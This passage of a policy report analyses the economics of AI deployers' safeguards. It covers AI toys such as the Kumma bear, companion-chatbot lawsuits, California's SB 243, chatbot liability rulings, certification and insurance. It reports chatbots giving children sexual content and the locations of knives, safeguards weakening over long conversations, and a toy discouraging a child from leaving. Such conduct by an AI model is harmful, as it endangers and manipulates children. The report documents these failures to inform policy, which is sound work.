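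A deployer that checks ages pays a fee for each customer and loses customers who refuse to show identification. Human review costs wages for each conversation a person reads, so the total cost grows with use unless the deployer reviews a smaller share of conversations.

### A small and a large deployer compared

Deployers rarely publish what they spend on safeguards, so the amounts in this example are invented. Two firms sell the same tutoring chatbot. Each takes in 4 cents per conversation and pays 3 cents for the model and hosting, which leaves a gross margin of 25%. The small firm has 20,000 customers and 10 million conversations a year, and the large one has 100 times as many of each.

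| Yearly cost | Small deployer | Large deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own filters | $0 | $0 |
| Added classifier, 0.1 cents per conversation | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human review of one conversation in 2,000, at $1 each | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Age checks, 50 cents per customer | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Testing before release | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Incident handling | $30,000 | $30,000 |
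| **Total** | **$105,000** | **$2,580,000** |
| Cost per conversation | 1.05 cents | 0.26 cents |
| Share of gross profit | 105% | 26% |

The classifier, human review and age checks take a quarter of gross profit at both firms. Testing and incident handling take another 80% of gross profit at the small firm and less than 1% at the large one. If the small firm had Figma's gross margin of 86%, all of these safeguards would take about 31% of its gross profit.

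The real gap is probably narrower. A large deployer serves more languages and kinds of customer, so it needs more tests and a bigger incident team. Even if it spent ten times as much on both, its total would be only 33% of gross profit. The small firm could cut its bill to $30,000 by spending $5,000 on testing and having the owner answer complaints, but it would then discover many of its product's faults only when customers complained.

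Fixed costs also affect whether a safeguard is worth having. If the $50,000 of testing prevents harm worth 0.2 cents per conversation, it prevents $2 million of harm at the large deployer but only $20,000 at the small one. The small firm would skip the test even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, and society would be no worse off. This problem is less common with truck equipment, because carriers buy most devices per truck. The closest parallel is the safety manager who reviews camera footage, whom a ten-truck fleet cannot afford. One test can be worthwhile for many small deployers together, for example when they all use the same ready-made chatbot.

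### What deployers report doing

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government sponsored, gives figures by firm size. The researchers asked 418 organisations that were using or introducing AI which of 45 responsible practices they had put in place.

| | 20–99 employees | 1,000 or more employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of practices in place | 13 | 16 |
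| Average score out of 100 | 40 | 47 |
| Share scoring 70 or more | 9% | 21% |
| Share with at least four years' use of AI | 12% | 35% |

The gap in the number of practices is modest, whereas in the 2024 survey of truck fleets the larger fleets were almost five times as likely as the smallest to use automatic emergency braking. Experience may explain part of the Australian gap, since organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54 on average and newer users scored 42. If that 12-point difference holds at firms of every size, experience accounts for about three of the seven points between small and large firms.

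Small firms most often used practices that need little specialist work, such as written guidelines. Among small firms, 39% had a way for a person to intervene in important AI decisions, compared with 37% of all organisations. The largest firms were more likely to document how they developed their AI and to check its training data for bias. This pattern is consistent with fixed costs holding small firms back, but large firms also build more of their own AI and so have more to document.

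Only 21% of organisations had checked a vendor's claims about the performance of AI they planned to buy. Some of the others may not have been buying any, but even among the highest-scoring organisations the figure was 50%. However, the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* reports that organisations with high-risk uses of AI adopted safeguards at nearly double the rate of those with low-risk uses. Deployers seem to respond to danger, although some high-risk users may be in industries where other laws already require care.

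Other surveys give very different results depending on what they ask. In Britain, 84% of businesses that used AI did at least some checking of its output, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of an earlier government survey. But BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had an AI governance programme, which takes staff and paperwork, whereas glancing at an email before sending it counts as checking. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if firms think they are behind. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study that found small and medium-sized firms building their own AI tools without adequate controls.

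Self-reports probably overstate safety. In the Australian survey, 54% of organisations rated their own testing highly, but only 34% said they tested regularly and rigorously. For human oversight, the figures were 58% and 37%. Among the lowest-scoring organisations, which averaged only four or five of the 45 practices, 81% still said they had AI standards or guidelines. Respondents led or influenced their organisation's AI strategy, so they were partly grading themselves. The survey also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, where fixed costs matter most.

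Employees may be a more reliable source. *More than 1 in 2 Aussie law firms have clear AI policies* (McNamara, 2026) describes a survey that asked lawyers whether their firm had given them a clear AI policy. Just over half of firms had one, and its strength often depended on the firm's size.

### What deployers disclose

Staufer and colleagues instead searched for eight kinds of published safety information on each of the 30 agents, such as the results of internal tests, testing by outsiders and known incidents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had also found limited safety information a year earlier, but the two indexes chose their agents differently, so they do not show a trend.

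A safeguard may exist even if the index has no entry for it, because the researchers used public information and did not test the agents. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. The index also covers prominent products, many from companies worth at least $1 billion. It therefore provides little evidence about firms like Kuse, though such firms are unlikely to publish more.

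The results for business platforms matter most to small deployers, because these platforms let a company build its own agent without writing code. The platforms lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. They also tended to offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer had to set up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires a person to approve an agent's actions by default, but the customer can turn this off. Turning it off saves staff time, so it works a little like a deletion credit on a truck.

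### How AI products differ from trucks

A deployer can add a filter to every copy of its product in an afternoon, whereas a device sold only on new trucks takes many years to reach the whole fleet. When a model developer improves its own filter, thousands of deployers may get the improvement without doing anything. A minimum requirement could therefore take effect much faster in AI than in trucking, and a badly designed one would be easier to correct.

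Safeguards can disappear just as quickly. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model gets the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but usually not the developer's filters, which tend to run on the developer's own computers. If the deployer then trains the model further on its own data, known as fine-tuning, it can weaken the refusal training too. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this can happen unintentionally, and that the firm making the change may know too little about the original model to spot the risk.

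Harvey's model is not necessarily less safe than the ones it used to rent, because Harvey may have added its own filters. But a deployer that is cutting costs by changing models has to pay separately for safeguards that its subscription used to include. This differs from trucking, where a carrier that switches to cheaper fuel keeps the same brakes.

AI harms are also harder to see than crashes. A serious truck crash leaves a police report and an entry in federal records. Bad advice from a chatbot leaves a transcript that perhaps only the user and the deployer can read, and any harm may come weeks later or might have happened anyway. BSI says 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year, but a "failure" could be anything from a wrong invoice to an injury. Victims who cannot trace a harm to a deployer cannot make the deployer pay for it, which lowers *s*, the share of the harm that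 the deployer bears.

However, a deployer that keeps its transcripts has far more data than a carrier. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful answer, and a new safeguard halves that rate. The small deployer in the example would go from about 100 harmful conversations a year to 50, a difference it could measure, whereas a ten-truck carrier learns almost nothing from its own crashes. But the harmful conversations are hard to find. If the deployer's reviewers read 5,000 random transcripts a year, they would find a harmful one about once every 20 years. The deployer therefore has to rely on its classifier or on complaints, and it may never learn about the harmful answers that both miss.

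## AI toys and companion chatbots

The AI toy market resembles small-carrier trucking more than any other AI market does. An AI toy is a stuffed animal, doll or robot that sends a child's speech over the internet to a chatbot and plays back the reply. The child can't judge whether the replies are safe, and the parent who bought the toy hears few of them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. Many of these toys cost around $100 and run on models from a few large developers.

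### What the testers found in the Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland* is the annual toy-safety report of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. In 2025 the group's testers bought four AI toys for $97 to $199 each. One could not stay connected to the internet long enough for them to test it. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of that name); and Miko 3, a $199 robot with a screen.

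The testers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that keep a child playing. A toy could answer the same question differently each time, so the results are only a sample of its answers and don't establish a failure rate. The testers were also adults who sometimes pressed a subject, so the results show what a toy could be led to say, but not how often a child would hear it.

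Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Buyers could choose a different model through a web page. The bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when it ran on a model from the French developer Mistral, so changing supplier would not have fixed the toy.

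In short conversations about sex and drugs, Kumma gave a little information and then changed the subject. Its responses were much worse in long conversations. In one, after some talk about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date, a tester mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term, listed several kinds and asked which the user would like to try. In other conversations, it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students without being prompted.

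A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again with each new message, so a few risky replies make another more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A toymaker that tests its product for only five minutes will miss this fault.

The other two toys did better. Miko 3 kept almost nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. The testers thought this might make it less engaging, but it should also make the robot cheaper to run, since the maker pays for less text. Grok's replies stayed within their limits even in long conversations. With the user's age set to five, however, Miko 3 said where to find matches, and a *New York Times* reporter's friend, by pressing harder, got another Curio toy to say where to find guns. Grok cost the same as Kumma, so a low price does not explain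 why Kumma was so much worse.

When a tester tried to leave, Miko 3 sometimes replied that it would be sad, and when one wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. It also suggested content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription. A company that earns money from a child's continued interest loses some revenue when its toy lets the child stop playing, so the side benefit *b* of that safeguard is negative.

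### The suspension and the bear's return

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later and that FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma teddy bear. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* reports that the bear returned the following week with what FoloToy called stronger child protections. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained kinks or how to light a match.

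FoloToy made these changes within weeks, so they were probably not very expensive. It had not made them before the toy went on sale, when nobody outside the company was checking. The publicity and the suspension came a day apart, so it is impossible to tell which did more to prompt the changes.

It is unclear whether the suspension lasted. At the relaunch, Gizmodo found FoloToy's website advertising GPT-4o, while Futurism found two versions of the newer GPT-5.1 on the page where customers choose a model. Both took this to mean that OpenAI had restored access. But in March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, writes that FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not use, opened a new account under another name, or run one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

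A new account would have been easy to get. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time. Google forbids using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use them.

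OpenAI says it monitors its customers' traffic for harm to minors, and it offers toymakers tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them. OpenAI also doesn't always know who its customers are. The Chinese company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. The threat to cut off access is weaker against toymakers that buy it through another company than against those the developer can identify. A banned toymaker can also come back under another name, as chameleon carriers do in trucking.

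### Later tests

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested the AI toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu in January and rated their risks unacceptable. It judged 27% of the toys' replies inappropriate for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Yet nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying an AI toy or device for their child, according to a poll that Common Sense Media released with the results.

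PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. The 2026 results below come from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and, for Miko 3, from Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

| Toy | PIRG's tests in late 2025 | PIRG's tests in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumma | Explicit sexual content in long conversations; locations of knives and pills | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
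| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Discussed "kink" | Explicit sexual advice; locations of knives and bleach |
| Miko 3 | Mostly guarded replies, but discouraged the user from leaving | Discouraged leaving less often; parents can turn the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok | Kept within its limits in long conversations | Picked up nearby conversation whenever it was on |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Not tested | Explicit sexual content; a ten-point list of places to find knives |

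The bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on, just like Kumma a year earlier. PIRG had already described the problem publicly and included transcripts, so GoLabs could have learned about it for free.

FoloToy and Alilo both had bad publicity in late 2025, and Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later FoloToy's toy had improved and Alilo's bunny had not. FoloToy had stopped selling for a while and its supplier had publicly suspended it, whereas Alilo's bunny stayed on the market. Two companies are too few to prove that the suspension made the difference, but bad publicity alone did not get Alilo to fix its toy.

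### Retailers and the state bans

*AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an NBC News test of a Contixo plush cat advertised for children as young as three. The cat's replies included graphic accounts of massacres and sexual violence. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it only after NBC contacted them. Walmart says it blocks connected children's toys that lack the certification it requires, so either the cat was certified or Walmart's check missed it.

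On November 23, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. Amazon had removed most of those aimed at children by December 2, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon now says brands must get approval before listing an AI toy and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. eBay had not done the same.

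This may be the strongest pressure toymakers have faced, because a small brand that can't sell on Amazon loses much of its access to American parents. But Amazon removed toys made by Miko and Curio along with those made by GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo, so toymakers lost their listings whether or not they had spent money on better safeguards. Pre-approval could reward the better toys if Amazon published its standard and tested against it. Fairplay, which helped organise the letter, complained that it was unclear how approval would work.

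Sellers can also get around a retailer's rules. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds while giving its age setting as 16 to 18. Some sellers may have done this to avoid the checks on children's products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, Amazon took down a plush bunny after a British group tested it. The toy was back within 48 hours under a different seller, and Amazon removed it again.

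Amazon had reasons to act besides the letter. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a four-year ban on making or selling certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16, which starts on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed a five-year ban on similar toys for children aged 12 and under on November 24, the day after the letter, and it takes effect on February 22. A bill in the Pennsylvania House proposed a three-year ban. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once that state's ban begins. Because the bans in California and New York would have ended some of Amazon's future sales anyway, it gave up only the rest by acting early.

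A ban is easier to enforce than a safety standard, since an inspector only has to check whether the toy contains a chatbot. But it gives toymakers no reason to improve their safeguards for the American market until the ban is close to expiring. State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the California bill, described it as a pause to get the protections right.

Mattel, which makes Barbie and was the toy company with the most to lose, had held back before either law. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, but Combs (2025) reports that it delayed its plans for AI toys after an outcry. Mattel has said that its first products will be for older customers and families. It had earlier withdrawn Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, after a backlash over hacking and privacy. A scandal over one doll could hurt sales of Mattel's other products, whereas a company with only one product has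 little else to protect.

### Companion apps and the failures of large firms

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media reports that 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in April and May 2025 had used an AI companion.

The audits don't show that the big services are much safer than the small ones, as we would expect them to be if thin margins were the main reason for poor safeguards. According to Robb's review, Nomi, a smaller app, limits itself to adults in its terms but does not effectively enforce the limit. Meta lets teenagers message its AI directly on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and Common Sense's tests found that the AI promoted harmful content and helped teenagers plan dangerous activities. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes an earlier Common Sense assessment, which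 concluded that companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika, should be off limits to minors.

These audits covered well-known services, so they provide little evidence about the many small imitators, which could be worse. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found that commercial chatbots generally lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. This makes it impossible to rank large and small apps properly on age checks, crisis responses or sexual content.

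The most serious known cases involve large or well-funded companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion the year before. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Murray and colleagues link that case to the fault they found in Kumma, whose safeguards weakened as conversations got longer.

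Both companies had the money for a better crisis procedure and an age check. But age checks drive away customers, and ending a troubling conversation shortens the session. The more business a service would lose by adding a safeguard, the more reason it has not to add one, even if the service is rich.

Large companies changed their products after the suits began. Character.AI announced new protections on the day Garcia sued, and in December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. That October the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. OpenAI added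 parental controls to ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued.

The lawsuits probably drove the early changes, because no law on companion chatbots existed yet. The October 2025 decision is harder to attribute because it followed within weeks of a federal inquiry and a new California law, and came just after Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a national ban on companion chatbots for minors.

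### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California and has no exemption for small firms. As enacted, it requires an operator to

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service;
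- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its crisis referrals and procedures.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The harm from a bad conversation is hard to put a price on, so without the minimum many cases would not be worth a lawyer's time.

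The duties towards minors have a weakness: they depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so an app that never asks has fewer duties than one that checks. A trucking carrier that stores its camera footage but never reviews the alerts has a similar incentive to avoid finding out. A toymaker that advertises to three-year-olds would find it harder to claim it didn't know its users were children, and a toy that presents itself as a child's best friend probably counts as a companion chatbot.

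The crisis procedure is the easiest duty for an outsider to check because the operator has to publish it. But a small operator can copy another company's page in an afternoon, and only a test of the chatbot would show whether it follows the procedure an hour into a conversation. The state does not yet have the figures to compare small operators with large ones, because the first annual reports are not due until July 2027.

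### Federal action and sellers with few assets

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The FTC was seeking information and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. All seven were well-known firms, including Meta, Snap and Character.AI, and none was a toymaker. Choosing such firms makes sense if the aim is to reach the most users, but it gave small sellers little reason to worry.

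In the same month, the FTC accused Apitor, a small Chinese maker of programmable robots, of letting another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. The robots had no chatbot, but a parent who won damages under SB 243 would have the same difficulty collecting from a seller whose main asset is a page on an online marketplace.

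## Customer-service chatbots

A business whose customer-service chatbot makes a mistake may have to honour a wrong price or pay a refund, or it may lose the customer's next order. Toymakers, by contrast, rarely lose money when a toy gives a child a bad answer. If deployers buy the safeguards that save them money, businesses will probably protect themselves well against costly chatbot mistakes.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

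When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver at the reduced bereavement fare. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt turned down a C$200 coupon and took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

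Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". National Magazine attributes the description of the chatbot as a separate entity to the airline, but it was Rivers's. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

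The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It may have been an older, scripted system, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of that month.

An award of this size gives an airline little reason to test its chatbot. Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare, so the wrong answer brought Air Canada two sales. The airline had to give back part of the money only because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for 15 months. The publicity probably cost the airline more than the award did. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted in National Magazine, asked whether it would have done better to settle.

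### Rulings and incidents since

A BMW dealership in Toronto lost about C$7,000 without going to court, about eleven times Moffatt's damages. The dealership's chatbot offered to buy back Zack Giacomelli's car for C$27,162.79, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. The dealership said the car was worth closer to C$20,000 and withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after CBC News called.

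Aesthetify, a small cosmetic-treatment clinic in Germany, used a chatbot built by a contractor. In April 2025, the chatbot said that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and asked whether the user wanted an appointment. Neither director had specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm and won in 2026.

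The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own web pages, which made no such claim. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial statements, so it did not matter how careful the clinic had been. It added that the clinic would have lost even if care did matter, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The clinic had also fixed the fault easily once the association complained, so it could have done so before launch.

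The fix was an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The filter is crude, because it also stops the chatbot from using the word for doctors the clinic has employed who are specialists.

The judgment requires the clinic to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus the costs of the case. If the clinic repeats the false claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time. This gives it a strong reason to keep the filter, but no such reason to test the chatbot's other answers. The court gave permission to appeal.

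DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. The firm notes that neither the Canadian nor the German case involved a major incident, and it knew of no similar American ruling as of June 2026. California has passed a law, AB 316, that bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

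Other German courts have ruled against companies that run their own models. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false statement about an association's funding (OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026)). In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false AI answers about two publishers, though Google can appeal (DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026)). So far, courts have broadened liability for chatbots' statements more than they have raised the amounts companies must pay.

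### Which mistakes the deployer pays for

Suppose a retailer's chatbot makes two kinds of mistake, each 100 times a year. In the first, it promises a customer $200 too much, and the retailer honours the promise. In the second, it wrongly tells a customer that a $200 refund is not available, and only five of the 100 customers find out and get their money. For $6,000 a year, the retailer could add a check that halves the number of either kind of mistake.

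The retailer buys the check on excessive promises because halving them saves it $10,000. Halving the wrongful refusals costs it $9,500 in extra refunds, on top of the $6,000. The side benefit *b* is negative here, as it was for carriers whose logging devices ended illegal driving hours. Both mistakes only move money between the retailer and its customers, but the retailer has a financial reason to correct only the first. A retailer that wants to treat its customers fairly might correct both if it knew about them. It will hear about the excessive promises from its accounts department, but most of the customers it wrongly refused will never complain.

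The adoption condition therefore predicts which safeguards deployers will buy without a requirement.

| Failure | Who bears most of the cost | Safeguard | Bought unprompted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price or offer too generous | Deployer | Limits on what the chatbot may promise | Yes |
| Embarrassing reply that spreads online | Deployer | Content filter | Yes |
| Leaked customer data | Deployer and the people in the data | Access limits, security tests | Often, especially if business clients insist |
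| Bad advice that nobody traces to the chatbot | Customer | Accuracy tests, review of transcripts | Seldom |
| Worse answers or more refusals for some groups | Those customers | Comparison of answers across groups | Seldom |
| Customer who cannot reach a person | Customer, unless the company loses a sale | Transfer to human staff | Mainly for people about to buy |

Biased refusals are especially hard for customers to detect because each customer sees only their own conversation and cannot tell whether the chatbot would have helped somebody with a different name or way of writing. The deployer could check by sending the same request under many names, but it has little financial incentive to pay for this test because biased refusals cost it little.

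### Clients' demands and certification

A deployer that sells to other businesses has another reason to buy safeguards. Before signing a contract, a large client may send the deployer a long questionnaire about security and ask for an independent audit. A deployer that cannot answer satisfactorily loses the sale, so even an expensive safeguard can pay for itself. The contract may also make the deployer pay if it leaks the client's data.

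Two certificates address such questions about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. AIUC-1, from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the behaviour of AI agents themselves. It has 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Sensiba, an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says many companies can pursue both certificates at once.

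To get AIUC-1 certification, a company collects evidence of its controls, and evaluators test the agent for false statements, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to attack. The company fixes the problems they find before an auditor signs the final report. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a seller of customer-service AI, says the company can then show a badge on its website and in sales material. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists certified companies in a registry for buyers and says certification involves new adversarial tests every quarter. Certification gives clients some of the safety information that shippers lack about carriers and parents lack about toys.

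It is unclear how many small deployers hold either certificate. One prominent holder of AIUC-1 is ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices that had just raised $500 million. More than three million voice agents run on its platform, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, so the audit must cost very little per agent. A small startup has to spread a similar cost over far fewer customers.

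A business that rents a certified platform benefits from those tests without commissioning its own, which reduces the fixed-cost problem for small deployers. But a test of the platform cannot show that each business has set up its chatbot correctly. Aesthetify's chatbot gave false answers even though the company's web pages were accurate on the point at issue.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Credit-rating agencies similarly earned fees from the companies they rated, and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has one reason to be stricter, since it could lose money when a certified agent causes a claim, though less of one if the established insurers behind its policies bear most of the loss.

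Clients also differ in how much pressure they apply. According to the auditor Schellman, the AIUC-1 consortium includes more than 60 security chiefs and other security leaders from large companies. They probably care most about leaks and attacks that would hurt their own employers. A hotel that rents a chatbot is less likely to ask for an audit, and few organisations in the Australian survey had even checked a vendor's claims.

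### Insurance for chatbot mistakes

Many businesses may already have insurance for AI mistakes without knowing it, because their policies neither mention AI nor rule it out. American insurers have been able to remove some of this cover since January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes:

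- The broadest covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- A narrower one covers only personal and advertising injury.
- The third covers bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and finished work.

Verisk's new general liability exclusions define generative AI to include any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That would include almost any modern chatbot.

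The exclusions would not have affected a claim like Moffatt's, because general liability insurance does not usually cover a customer's purely financial loss. They matter more if a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose and a patient is hurt. Errors-and-omissions insurance covers financial losses from bad service, but the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies too.

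Nobody yet knows how many insurers use these exclusions, and Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO versions, could not give a number. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most kinds of policy. She also thinks some will leave it out to avoid losing customers, or will cover AI for an extra premium.

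The judgment-proof argument implies that the effect of an insurance exclusion depends on the deployer's wealth. A rich company that loses its cover has to pay for any harm itself, so it has more reason to prevent harm than it did under a policy whose premium ignored its safeguards. A startup with few assets becomes slightly more careful at best, and its victims can collect almost nothing.

Specialist insurance partly fills the gap. In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs that covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Unlike truck insurers, which generally waited for a fleet's claims to fall, AIUC looks at safeguards from the start and ties its cover to certification. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

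This approach suits chatbots because an insurer can cheaply run thousands of trial conversations before it signs a policy, whereas a truck insurer cannot stage thousands of crashes. But the trials predict claims only if they resemble what real customers ask, and insurers have few past claims to compare them with. It is also unclear whether a certified company that adds another safeguard pays a lower premium. If it doesn't, it has a reason to meet the standard but not to go beyond it. Deployers have no reason to seek certification if they don't want insurance and their clients don't demand it.

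### What deployers install first

In the surveys of deployers described earlier, quick checks of AI output are far more common than formal governance programmes. That could be because checks protect the firm from its own mistakes, or because they are cheap. The surveys do not record the order in which firms added safeguards, so they cannot test the prediction directly.

The individual cases mostly fit. Aesthetify added a filter within two weeks of a legal threat, though the filter blocked only the words that had caused the trouble. ElevenLabs insured against false answers and data leaks, which can cost a company or its clients money. But these cases give a flattering picture because they come from mistakes that somebody noticed and from a company that wanted to advertise its safeguards. Customers who follow bad advice and never suspect the chatbot have no reason to sue or call a newspaper.

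The best evidence that deployers neglect a safeguard concerns transfers to human staff, which cost a company wages and mostly save the customer's time. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) says Californians often spend hours in automated systems without getting help, and that the delays can affect their access to medication, travel and utilities. The governor has signed Zbur's bill, AB 1609, which addresses this. The office had an interest in making the problem sound serious, but business opposition to the bill also suggests that many companies would not offer transfers voluntarily. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, warned that an earlier version would impose "massive costs".

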